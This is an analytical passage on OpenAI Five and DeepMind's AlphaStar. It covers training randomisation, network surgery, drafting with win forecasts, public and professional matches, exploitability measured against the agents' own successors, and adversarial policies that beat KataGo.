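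Pajkatt had exposed the one-on-one bot's weakness with items by buying an early magic wand. OpenAI Five followed a fixed shopping list for each hero in matches against humans, but in training the system randomly deleted items from the list and inserted others in proportion to how often human players bought them for that hero. The agent therefore sometimes faced odd purchases without an engineer having to think of them first. These purchase frequencies were the only data from human games that the system used.

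However, random items are a limited substitute for a human's plan. Pajkatt had built a plan around his wand, whereas a copy of the agent that receives an unusual item by chance has none, and the rest of its items may not fit. Berner and colleagues note that a team with random items probably plays worse than one with the standard lists, so the agent may have learned that unusual items are a sign of a weak opponent.

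The team added lane assignments to solve a different problem. At one stage, the agents habitually moved as a group of five in a single lane and fought whoever they met. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold from the other two lanes. The system therefore assigned each hero to a random subset of lanes and deducted reward for every second the hero spent elsewhere, until a randomly chosen time in the game.

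Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, found little benefit, and concluded that the rule may not have been necessary. It is the only one of these randomisations that they report switching off, so the case for the others rests mostly on the general argument for variety and on OpenAI's experience with the earlier bots. They also don't report testing the two versions against humans. Agents trained without lane assignments could do equally well against other agents and still be less prepared for people who split up across the map.

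### Surgery

While OpenAI Five was training, the team added heroes and items, and Valve released new versions of Dota 2. Starting again after each change would have been too slow, so the team moved the trained weights into a modified network and continued training, a process it called surgery.

The aim was for the new network to act exactly like the old one at first. Let $E$ be the program that turns a game state $s$ into inputs for the old policy $\pi$, and let $\hat E$ and $\hat\pi$ be the new versions. Surgery then tries to ensure that

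$$\hat\pi(\hat E(s))=\pi(E(s))\quad\text{for every game state } s.$$

New inputs only need connections with zero weights. When a change adds units inside the network, the connections into those units get random weights and the connections out of them get zeros, so the new units don't affect the rest of the network until training changes those zeros.

Some changes to the network could not preserve its behaviour exactly. In August 2018, the team doubled the size of the recurrent layer, which increased the network from about 44 million weights to 157 million. The units in this layer feed back into one another, so adding random weights would have changed the old behaviour, but setting the new weights to zero would have kept the new units identical to each other throughout training. The team used random weights that were just small enough not to lower the agent's rating.

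A simpler change helped with wards, which are items that players place on the map to reveal the area around them. The network had used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place wards, and it often dropped wards in the direction it was walking. OpenAI made two copies of that output, one for each purpose, so that further training could adjust them separately.

Changes to the rules needed more care, because a network that behaves exactly as before can be unsuited to the new game. One example is buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When the team first let the network make this decision instead of a script, it chose badly. Every copy then played with teammates and opponents who misused buyback, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to their mistakes. The team therefore introduced such features gradually, raising the share of training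 games that used them from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated part of the surgery by tracing which weights each input affects. As a test, they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that played the world champions, and their method carried over 98.68% of its weights. This percentage doesn't measure how well the network would play a new hero. Surgery preserves an agent's skill with its old heroes, but the agent still has to learn a new one by playing.

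OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. To see how much time this had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months, so they estimated that restarting after each surgery would have taken 40 months. However, Rerun used only about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and eventually won more than 98% of games against it. OpenAI Five had stopped improving at a lower level, which suggests that learning the game in stages did lasting harm to its play.

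### How many heroes can one network learn?

The network could handle more than 17 heroes, at least early in training. Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch with pools of 5 to 80 heroes. They rated all the agents in games with only the five heroes from the smallest pool. This favoured agents with small pools, which had spent more of their training on those five.

The agent with 80 heroes learned almost as fast as the one with 17. Berner and colleagues measured a speedup factor of about 0.8, which is the amount of training the 17-hero agent needed to reach a given rating divided by the amount the 80-hero agent needed. They describe this as 20% slower, though strictly it means that the 80-hero agent needed about 25% more training. The agent with only five heroes did surprisingly badly at first, but Berner and colleagues suspect that this run was unstable for some other reason.

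This is good evidence that skill carries over between lineups. In the rating games, both teams always used the same five heroes. With 80 heroes, a random draw produces that exact matchup about once in $6\times10^{14}$ games, so the agent had almost certainly never played it. Practising those heroes in other lineups was nearly as good as practising the matchup itself. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the other 75 heroes. None of them appeared in the rating games, so the agent could have played some of them terribly and still had the same score.

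OpenAI also tried to expand the main agent's hero pool, with less success. After The International in August 2018, it spent several weeks training the agent with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the agent reached about 5,000 MMR, better than roughly 95% of human players, but it wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level with them before the match against the world champions in April 2019, so OpenAI went back to a smaller pool for that match.

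OpenAI had not had time to find the cause but suggested three possibilities. The network may have been too small for so many heroes. The system may have needed a better way of choosing opponents and lineups for the larger pool. Or the new heroes may have needed more time to catch up with the old ones. OpenAI compared the last possibility to a person learning a new hero when everyone else has already mastered theirs.

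Learning 80 heroes caused only a small delay while 25 were too many because the experiments measured different things. With 80 heroes, the agent learned all of them together from the start, so while it still played Earthshaker badly, its opponents were equally unskilled. The new heroes in the pool of 25 joined an agent that had been training for months, and they had to meet a much higher standard. Berner and colleagues' other experiments on early training used milestones of up to 175 on TrueSkill, while the version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254. A gap of only 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games.

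An agent might therefore learn the basics of 80 heroes quickly but need far longer to play them all at a professional level. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown could get worse later in training. Their result with Rerun also raises the possibility, which OpenAI did not list, that the main agent had become hard to teach after so many surgeries. If so, starting again with 25 heroes might have worked better. Nobody at OpenAI reported training an agent with a large pool all the way to a professional level, so it remained unclear whether this could be done in Dota 2. Researchers later trained a 40-hero agent for another game, Honor of Kings.

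### Turning a win forecast into a drafter

OpenAI Five's training games began with random heroes, so it never practised the draft. The team later built a program to choose lineups. This program used an extra network output that estimated the chance of winning from the current game state.

The team added this win forecast in late June 2018 to see how the agent rated its position. Training it was awkward because the agent learned from segments of about 30 seconds, most of which ended long before the game did. If a segment included the end of the game, the target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Otherwise, the target was the network's own forecast at the end of the segment. Forecasts near the end of a game became accurate first, and they then served as targets for forecasts at earlier moments.

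On the first frame, games differ almost only in which ten heroes are playing, so the first forecast is an estimate of how good the matchup is. In one week, OpenAI created an artificial first frame for each of the roughly 11 million matchups in its pool of 18 heroes and wrote a program to search the results.

The search uses minimax, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. If $d$ is the set of heroes chosen so far and $\hat p(d)$ is the forecast for a complete matchup, the value of a draft is

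$$V(d)=\begin{cases}\hat p(d) & \text{if all ten heroes are chosen}\\ \max_h V(d+h) & \text{if it is the agent's turn}\\ \min_h V(d+h) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is any hero still available. Suppose the agent can take Sniper or Viper before the opponent makes the last pick. If Sniper leads to a 70% or a 50% chance of winning, depending on the opponent's choice, and Viper leads to 62% or 58%, the program takes Viper. Its worst case is 58%, compared with 50% for Sniper.

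The forecast was trained on self-play games, so it approximates $W_m(\pi,\pi)$, the agent's chance of winning against itself in matchup $m$, rather than $W_m(\pi,\sigma)$, its chance against a human team $\sigma$. The two can differ a lot if humans play a hero differently from the agent. Berner and colleagues mention that people play Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, very differently from OpenAI Five. A human who aims Earthshaker's Fissure well would also get more out of that hero than the agent did.

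Even so, the drafter gave OpenAI Five a real advantage because it could steer each game towards matchups that the agent played well. In Computing's *Video games, not killer robots, might hold the future of AI*, the AI researcher Mike Cook pointed out that removing most heroes upsets the balance between the rest, and that people aren't used to the result. The human players therefore also had to cope with somewhat new matchups.

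### The Benchmark

OpenAI tested the drafter in public at its Benchmark event on August 5, 2018. The opponents, Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander, ranked among the top 0.05% of players, and four had played professionally. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier. The agent chose its own lineup for two games, and the audience chose it for the third.

After the first draft, the forecast was a 95% chance that OpenAI Five would win, although human observers thought the matchup was about even. The agent won in less than 22 minutes. After the second draft, the forecast was 76.2%, and the agent won in just under 25 minutes. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018), Fogged put the humans' chances at about 5% if the agent was allowed to draft.

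The audience then picked OpenAI Five's heroes to make it lose. According to GosuGamers' *Bots decimate Humans in the OpenAI exhibition match*, the audience chose only cores, the heroes who need a lot of gold to become strong. Normally a team also has supports, who can be useful without much gold. The agent's forecast chance of winning was 2.9% before the game and rose to 17% during it, but the agent lost after almost 36 minutes.

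The bad lineup was probably an important reason for OpenAI Five's loss. Its forecast chance of winning was only 2.9% before the game began, as the audience had intended. But that figure is the agent's chance of winning with this lineup against itself. A better player might have known how to share out the gold or survive until the heroes became strong, so the lineup may have been bad partly because OpenAI Five played it badly.

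The pseudonymous writer gwern collected reactions from viewers of the game, who also thought that the agent had no coherent strategy in the middle and late game and made many plain mistakes. Berner and colleagues describe a similar weakness early in training, when the agent fought in large groups from the start of each game, won quickly if this worked and couldn't recover if it didn't.

However, mistakes in a losing position are weaker evidence of poor skill than they seem. If nearly every action leads to defeat, the difference in outcome between a sensible action and a silly one may be too small for the agent to learn from. An agent can then play strangely when it's far behind and still play well in an even game. The viewers' observations would fit both this explanation and the possibility that the agent never learned the late game.

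To separate the effect of the lineup from the effect of the policy, OpenAI would have needed to vary one while keeping the other the same. It could have had the humans play the audience's lineup against OpenAI Five, or had a stronger agent play that lineup against the same humans. It would also have needed more than one game of each kind. The game-theoretic value of the matchup is unknown, so nobody can say how far short of it the agent fell.

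The same uncertainty applies to the two wins. The forecast for the first game was 95%, so OpenAI Five may have won it largely because of the draft. Cook also thought much of its advantage came from the draft. The Benchmark therefore showed that the agent and its drafter together could beat very strong players, but not how good the agent would be with a lineup that suited both sides equally.

### Two losses at The International

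OpenAI Five got such lineups later that month at The International in Vancouver. A third party chose the heroes for both teams to make the games even, according to gabhernandez's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* (2018). The agent lost to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming on August 22 and to a team of Chinese stars on August 23. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

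The rules had also changed to give each team a single courier that the enemy could kill, instead of five invulnerable ones. The five couriers had brought the agent's heroes a constant supply of healing items, so they could keep attacking when a normal team would have had to return to base and recover. OpenAI wrote on August 23 that it had begun training with one courier six days earlier. The project's log dates the switch to August 18, four days before the first game.

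OpenAI did not believe that the courier had caused the losses. It thought the agent needed more training and bug fixes, and that the remaining scripts should give way to learned behaviour. OpenAI had an interest in this view, and four to six days is a short time in which to unlearn a style of play. But the other results from that year lend it some support:

| Date (2018) | Opponent | Agent's lineup | Couriers per team | Result for OpenAI Five |
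|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Benchmark team | Own draft | 5 | Won 2 of 2 |
| August 5 | Benchmark team | Audience's choice | 5 | Lost |
| August 9 | Team Secret | Own draft | 5 | Won 1 of 3 |
| August 22 | paiN Gaming | Third party's choice | 1 | Lost |
| August 23 | Chinese stars | Third party's choice | 1 | Lost |
| October 5 | Team Lithium | From The International | 1 | Won 2 of 2 |
| October 5 | Team Lithium | Own draft | 1 | Won |

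The private games against Team Secret, a professional team, are the most useful comparison. OpenAI Five lost two of three even with its old couriers and its own drafts, so it could evidently lose to top professionals without the new rules or someone else's lineup. By October, it was winning with one courier and with lineups from The International, so neither made victory impossible. This comparison is also imperfect because Team Lithium was a different opponent, the agent had trained for six more weeks, and Berner and colleagues don't say whether it took the same side of each matchup as before.

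Just before The International, on August 17, the team also moved to a new version of Dota 2, and the next day it removed some inputs that it labelled "cheating". In the last few days, it made hurried changes to the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of games alters the network. Berner and colleagues later listed these changes among the project's bloopers. The opponents, lineups, couriers, game version, inputs and learning rate all differed from the Benchmark, so it's impossible to tell from two games which difference mattered most.

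Losing twice wasn't very surprising. In an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Greg Brockman recalled that OpenAI had given itself a 30% to 40% chance of winning. If that was its chance in each game, it had a 36% to 49% chance of losing both.

The games showed some gaps in what the agent had learned. In the match against paiN, one of the agent's heroes cast its most important spell with no enemies nearby, according to comments by Cook that gwern relayed. The agent also misused the Refresher Shard, an item that makes spells ready to use again. Roshan drops it only when he dies for the third time, so Cook thought the agent probably had little experience with it. Both human teams also found ways to trap the agent's heroes in places it hadn't learned to escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*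 (2018). Every hero was from the pool, so these failures seem to come from opponent shifts or rare situations.

Brockman warned against reading too much into such mistakes. He recalled that the tester who had once beaten the one-on-one bot blamed its losses on its odd habits, but the bot still had those habits when it began to beat him. If they had been important, Brockman argued, training would have removed them. His argument is fair for habits that show up in most games, but less convincing for an item that appears after Roshan's third death or a trap that only humans set, because training can correct only mistakes that come up often enough to affect the agent's results.

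### Heroes from outside the pool

Training on random lineups prepared OpenAI Five for millions of matchups, but only among heroes it had practised with. Berner and colleagues report no games that included any other hero, and OpenAI's posts about the Benchmark, The International and the match against the world champions don't mention any either.

A few of OpenAI's results come close to showing how the agent handles unfamiliar heroes. When the team expanded the pool to 25 heroes, OpenAI published the level the agent reached with the new heroes after weeks of practice, but not the level at which it started. Old agents also met unfamiliar heroes in rating games, but Berner and colleagues give no figures for how much this weakened their play, and those agents also had to deal with new items and rules.

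New versions of Dota 2 were another partial test, because they altered the abilities of familiar heroes. Berner and colleagues found that the agent usually played well enough after an update to adapt smoothly, which suggests that it could tolerate moderate changes. But they again don't report its win rate before it had trained on the new version. OpenAI also dropped the hero Lich when an update changed him too much.

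OpenAI claimed one kind of zero-shot transfer, meaning success at a task without any training on it. In 2019, it let humans play on the same team as the agent, which had previously played only with copies of itself. This worked better than the developers had expected, though only the teammates were new and the heroes still came from the usual pool.

OpenAI could have tested directly whether its agent could cope with an unfamiliar hero, and the test would not have been difficult by the project's standards. It could have trained an agent on 16 of the 17 heroes, then given the missing hero to the opposing team to see whether the agent could play against it, and to the agent to see whether it could play as that hero. Irpan (2019) thought that strategies from a limited pool might not carry over to the full game, and regretted how much this limited what people could learn from the agent. He also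 doubted that OpenAI would enlarge the pool, since it had no more public matches planned and the training was already very expensive.

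## OpenAI Five against the world champions and the public

OpenAI Five had an unusually large test against opponents it had not faced in training, though only within its pool of 17 heroes. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, and then lost only 42 of 7,257 games against the public. A few months later, a second agent that OpenAI had trained from scratch beat it in almost every game.

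### How training chose the opponents

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions, which Berner and colleagues included to prevent forgetting.

The system added a copy of the agent to its pool of past opponents after every ten iterations, or rounds of training. The run had passed 220,000 iterations by April 2019, enough for about 22,000 copies. Many early ones were too weak to be useful, so the system gave each version $i$ a quality score $q_i$ and drew it with probability

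$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{q_j}}$$

where $N$ is the number of saved versions. This formula, called a softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A new version started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat version $i$, the system lowered that version's score:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N p_i},\qquad \eta=0.01$$

If the old version won, its score stayed the same.

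Suppose there are three saved versions with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the system draws them 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5% of the time. A win by the current agent over the first version lowers that version's score by $0.01/(3\times 0.090)=0.037$ and its probability to 8.7%. A win over the third version would lower that version's score by only 0.005.

The division by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the system draws some versions less often. If the current agent beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, the score falls on average by

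$$p_i\times w_i\times\frac{\eta}{N p_i}=\frac{\eta\,w_i}{N}$$

for each game against a past version. The $p_i$ cancels, so a version's score falls faster the more reliably the current agent beats it, however rarely they meet. Compare a version that always loses with one that still wins half the time. After 200 games per saved version, their scores have moved apart by 1, and the system is 2.7 times as likely to draw the stronger one as it would have been without those games. With 20,000 saved versions, this takes about 4 million games, a small part of the roughly 100 million that OpenAI Five played against its past.

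If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others keep falling, and it gradually comes back into use. This only works if the old versions keep their skill. They had to undergo surgery along with the current agent to play under the latest rules, and Berner and colleagues point out that a faulty surgery would have left them permanently weaker.

However, every opponent in the pool was an earlier version of the current agent. The scores determined which versions it played, but if none had ever avoided fights for a whole game, no set of scores could have given it an opponent that did.

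### The match against OG

After its two losses at The International in 2018, OpenAI Five won every game that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams. It won three against Team Lithium in October, four against SG Esports in January and three against Alliance in February. OpenAI credits the improvement to longer training, which used eight times as much computing power in total. The final version won 99.9% of games against the one from The International, though the games used newer rules that only the final version had trained on.

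Two of the games against SG Esports were mirror matches, and the agent won both in under 28 minutes. Its drafter usually gave it an edge, but couldn't when both teams had the same heroes. The wins are therefore some evidence, though from a small sample against one team, that the agent could win without a drafting advantage. The 2018 Benchmark lacked this evidence because the agent won with its own lineups and lost with a bad one.

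OpenAI Five played OG on April 13, 2019, in a best-of-three match. Irpan noted that a ranking based on tournament results placed OG only 11th in the world, but he didn't think this mattered much because the agent had also beaten other professional teams. The rules still limited both teams to heroes the agent could play and excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unorthodox lineup for the first game to exploit OpenAI Five's perceived weaknesses against early surprise attacks and randomness. One of their picks was Riki, an invisible hero that people play very differently from how OpenAI Five does.

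About five minutes into the game, OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession, and the agent's predicted chance of winning fell. Around 18 minutes in, the agent killed three of OG's heroes, gathered its own heroes in the middle lane and predicted a 95% chance of winning. It won after 38 minutes, and the second game lasted only 21 minutes.

The draft probably helped OpenAI Five. According to notes gwern posted during the match, the agent's forecast of its chance of winning after the draft was about 70% in the first game and 60% in the second. OG lost the second game faster even though the forecast was closer to even, which suggests that the draft was not the main reason for the result.

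OG's captain, N0tail, thought his team could learn to beat OpenAI Five. Irpan quotes an interview after the match in which N0tail said that OG would win at least one of five more games and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He believed the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map. Irpan expected that, with enough people trying, someone would find a strange strategy that worked.

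### Four days of public games

OpenAI opened the agent to the public from April 18 to April 21 for OpenAI Five Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently, since a win over the world champions didn't prove that the agent could handle everything the Dota 2 community might try. Visitors to The International had already shown in 2017 that people could exploit OpenAI's one-on-one bot.

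OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. However, its opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, sometimes right after the draft. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because the agent never abandoned a game itself, but acknowledged that a few had probably ended for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. This figure probably slightly understates the agent's strength, since most people who gave up were presumably losing or expected to lose.

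GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that humans first won after 459 games and just over six hours. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and their game took 45 minutes. GamesBeat counts 115 individual winners over the four days, with an average MMR of 6,500, so most were very strong players.

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning for the event. Every team therefore faced the same version, and a team that found a strategy that worked could use it again.

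Few teams beat OpenAI Five more than once. The 29 winning teams had 13 wins beyond their first wins, and one team with ten wins accounts for nine of those, leaving four repeat wins among the other 28 teams. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) instead credits three other teams with three wins in a row each, which would make six repeat wins. The sources may have counted teams with changing members differently. Twenty-nine teams with no shared members would have 145 players, but there were only 115 individual winners, so some people must have won with more than one team.

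GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. These teams must have played about 175 games in total, or six per team, while the average team played just over two. Persistence may have helped them win, or good players may have kept playing.

### How one team won ten games

ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak. A team with an even chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team had almost certainly found a method that usually worked.

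The players avoided fighting. They split-pushed, attacking in separate lanes instead of meeting the enemy as a group, and killed the agent's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the agent's heroes had trouble breaking in even when nobody was defending.

The players also used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings unseen. Once they exposed the agent's ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items that do extra damage to buildings. ONE Esports reports that the agent was slow to defend it.

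This strategy fits Berner and colleagues' description of OpenAI Five, which relied heavily on large group battles. Earlier versions had fallen far behind when opponents avoided early fights. An agent that trains against copies that favor fighting gets little practice against a team that avoids it. Split-pushing is well known among human players, so it was new only to the agent.

The limited hero pool may have made split-pushing less effective against OpenAI Five. In the discussion gwern hosted, one commenter argued that the 17 heroes included none of the highly mobile ones that make split-pushing effective. Another pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise a 17-hero version of the game when they had real tournaments to prepare for. If they were right, a larger pool would have changed the matchups and given opponents better ways to exploit a weakness the agent already had.

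Players found other weaknesses and shared them on Reddit and Discord. Some came from the agent's scripted behavior, such as buying items. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called these "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but thought that the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility. Developers agreed with players that the agent couldn't see where Sniper's Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, had landed. Its heroes walked into the area and left only after they began to take damage. More self-play might have improved their response, but they couldn't have seen the spell without a new input.

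Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The results mostly support him. In 2017, visitors needed only one night to claim all 50 prizes for beating the one-on-one bot, whereas fewer than 1% of teams in Arena won even once. But one team won ten times, which shows that OpenAI Five had at least one weakness that skilled players could use repeatedly.

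### Why a 99% win rate can hide high exploitability

A win rate measures how an agent does on average against a particular group of opponents, while exploitability depends on how it does against the best possible opponent. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, people in Arena scored an average of about −0.99 against OpenAI Five. This average puts no upper limit on what a better opponent could score.

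Rerun, the agent that OpenAI trained from scratch on the final version of the game, gives a lower limit on OpenAI Five's exploitability. It won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five, for an average score of at least $0.98-0.02=0.96$. If the two agents played each side equally often, equilibrium play would have held Rerun to an average of zero. A best response would have done at least as well as Rerun, so OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.96. That is close to the maximum of 1, which is the exploitability of a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors.

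Rerun trained by self-play with the same heroes and rules as OpenAI Five, not to find flaws in it, and probably won because it was better at Dota 2 in general. Its results therefore don't reveal a particular trick for beating OpenAI Five. They also don't show how Rerun would have done against the team that won ten games, and Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and human teams. Rerun might have defended its base better, or it might have had the same weakness, since it learned in much the same way.

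Results against people can also overstate the quality of an agent's strategy. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical person's visual reaction time of about 250. It also received all the visible information at once, while a human has to click around the map. Berner and colleagues didn't think these differences introduced significant bias. Still, a human team has to survive the agent's fast, well-coordinated attacks before it can exploit a strategic flaw, and another program with the same inputs and reflexes would survive them more easily.

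### Trained adversaries in Go

An agent can beat a superhuman opponent without being stronger overall. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, a leading Go program that learned through self-play. They trained adversarial policies, which are agents built to beat one particular opponent. In ordinary self-play, both sides keep improving, so a weakness may disappear before anyone learns to exploit it. An adversary can keep practising against the same mistakes because its opponent is fixed, which makes it a practical approximation of a best response.

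The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, which puts its exploitability at 0.94 or more. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

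These results suggest that an agent with a long winning record can still have exploitable flaws. In his post on the OG match, Irpan mentioned that a version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had won all 60 of its games against professionals. One commenter in gwern's discussion wrote that finding flaws in AlphaGo had proved impossible, and guessed that this was because it searched possible future moves. KataGo also searches, but the adversaries still beat it. In theory, Go should also be an easier case than Dota 2, because both players see the whole board and self-play is more likely to approach an equilibrium.

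Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's core vulnerability remained even in versions that had trained against their attack. An agent can learn to answer the examples it has seen without learning what they have in common, and a new adversary can then look for a variation that still works. A defence therefore needs testing against new adversaries trained specifically to beat the defended agent, as well as the old one.

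OpenAI could have run a similar experiment by freezing OpenAI Five and training another agent against it with the same 17 heroes, but Berner and colleagues report no such test. DeepMind, by contrast, included exploiters in AlphaStar's training.

The crowd in Arena had much less time to search for ways to beat OpenAI Five than a trained adversary would. The average team played just over two games, and the public played about one competitive game in total for every 70,000 that the agent had played in training. People had no time to try thousands of small variations of a plan. But they began with years of knowledge about Dota 2 and could try split-pushing on the first day. An adversary starting from random play might take a long time to discover split-pushing, for the same reasons that self-play had not prepared OpenAI Five for it.

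The Arena results therefore give a good estimate of how often players like those who signed up would win in their first few games, but a much less reliable one of how they would do after a month of practice against the same version. N0tail's prediction that OG would win reliably after 50 games remains untested, but the ten-game streak makes it more plausible.

### Playing with human teammates

OpenAI Five adapted better to unfamiliar behaviour from teammates. In training, each copy's teammates had been other copies, which acted much as it would have. At the OG event, OpenAI gave the agent human teammates. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with three copies of the agent on each team.

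OpenAI had considered a cooperative match like this for The International in 2018 but assumed that the agent would need special training. The agent received no such training, but Sheever recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", and testers said they felt supported by their teammates. During Arena, 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode, according to WIN.gg.

The copies of the agent apparently still played sensibly with human teammates, who might arrive late to a fight or retreat at the wrong time. This is evidence that the policy did not depend on its teammates being fully predictable. But OpenAI published no win rates showing how much a human teammate weakened the team. The exhibition match couldn't show this either, because each side had two humans. A better test would have been to play mixed teams against five copies of the agent, and then against five humans.

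Teammates are also an easier test than opponents, because even a clumsy teammate is trying to help the team win. An opponent can look for whatever the agent handles worst and exploit it again in the next game.

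## AlphaStar's first matches, with one race on one map

In December 2018, four months after OpenAI Five's losses at The International, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, each by five games to none. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts that DeepMind kept the results secret until January 24, 2019, when it showed recordings of the games in a live broadcast. That day MaNa, one of the two players, beat a new version of AlphaStar. Both sides played Protoss in all eleven games, so the games tested AlphaStar against new strategies but not in new matchups.

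### One matchup out of nine

DeepMind trained these agents only for Protoss against Protoss, on the Catalyst map in version 4.6.2 of the game. It chose a single race to save training time and to reduce the variance in results among its own agents. It added that the same process would work for training new agents to play any race. This claim did not cover how the existing agents would play with or against Zerg or Terran, and DeepMind reported no games with either race. An agent that had fought only Protoss might, for example, have overestimated the gain from winning a battle against Zerg, whose players can replace a lost army quickly.

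DeepMind accidentally tested the agents on new maps. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, told players after the broadcast that the team had left the map setting blank on an internal leaderboard, so the agents had played on all the maps then in use for ranked games. He said they were still quite strong, but not as good as in the broadcast games. A new map changes distances and paths but not the units, so it is probably a smaller change than a new race.

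### From human games to a league

AlphaStar began by imitating anonymised human games released by Blizzard, the maker of StarCraft II, whereas OpenAI Five began with random play. The resulting agent won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of an average human. DeepMind then used copies of this agent to start a league, a population of agents that trained against one another for 14 days. The team regularly froze existing agents and branched new ones from them, and the new agents learned by playing others in the league. Some agents played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft II.

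Imitation gave the agents a range of human openings that they might never have found through self-play. Vinyals said imitation was the only way the team had found to keep agents from settling on crude early attacks. David Silver, the project's other leader, said the team also trained the agents to keep trying human-like behaviour throughout.

To make the league more varied, DeepMind gave its agents different goals. One agent might try to beat a particular rival, while another tried to beat many rivals and build more of a certain unit. Vinyals gave the example of an agent that earned a reward of 1 for a win, or 2 if it won after building at least one Disruptor, a unit that fires explosive energy balls. Early in training, agents favoured risky surprise attacks, but strategies that built stronger economies later replaced these. Each agent therefore faced more styles of play than its own earlier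 versions could have provided, but every opponent still played Protoss.

### The Nash distribution of a population

DeepMind chose the agents for its matches from the league's Nash distribution. This distribution gives each agent a probability such that no agent in the league wins more than half its games, on average, against opponents drawn with these probabilities. It is an equilibrium strategy for a game in which two people each secretly pick an agent from the league, and the two agents then play each other.

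Here is an invented league of four agents. Each row gives an agent's win rate against the agent in each column:

| | A | B | C | D | Average against the others | Nash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 70% | 63% | 1/3 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 10% | 33% | 1/6 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 1/2 |
| D | 30% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 53% | 0 |

Against the mixture, A wins

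$$\tfrac13\times 50\%+\tfrac16\times 80\%+\tfrac12\times 40\%=50\%$$

of its games. B and C also win 50%, and D wins 45%. D has a better average than C but gets no weight, because its average depends on crushing B. C gets the most weight because it is the only agent that beats A.

Three agents that beat one another equally often in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each get a third of the weight, while an agent that beats all the others gets all of it. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that the distribution can jump suddenly from the first case to the second as the win rates change. In practice, often only a few agents get any weight. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied the method to ten teams in a simulated ball game, and only three received any weight. As part of a circular pattern, the first of these avoided defeat in 59.7% of its games against the second,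 and the second avoided defeat in 71.1% of its games against the third.

In Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), Silver calls the chosen agents "the least exploitable set of five agents out of the league". The qualifier "out of the league" is important because a newcomer that beat A, B and C 70% of the time would also beat the mixture 70% of the time, even though no agent in the table can do better than break even against the mixture.

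DeepMind also drew its agents without replacement, so a professional met a different one in each game. This differs slightly from the equilibrium strategy. In the invented league, three such games would use A, B and C once each, whatever their probabilities, and an opponent that played like A would win 57% of the time on average. But it probably made AlphaStar harder for people to beat, because a weakness they found in one agent might be missing from the next. In OpenAI Five Arena, a team could use the same trick against the same agent ten times.

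### Ten wins in December

The first opponent, TLO, usually plays Zerg, but he played this match as Protoss, in the only matchup AlphaStar could play. He practised about a hundred games as Protoss before the match on December 12, and Synced quotes his estimate that he was "not pro level" with it. DeepMind considered him a Grandmaster with Protoss, but he said he had made many mistakes because it wasn't his race.

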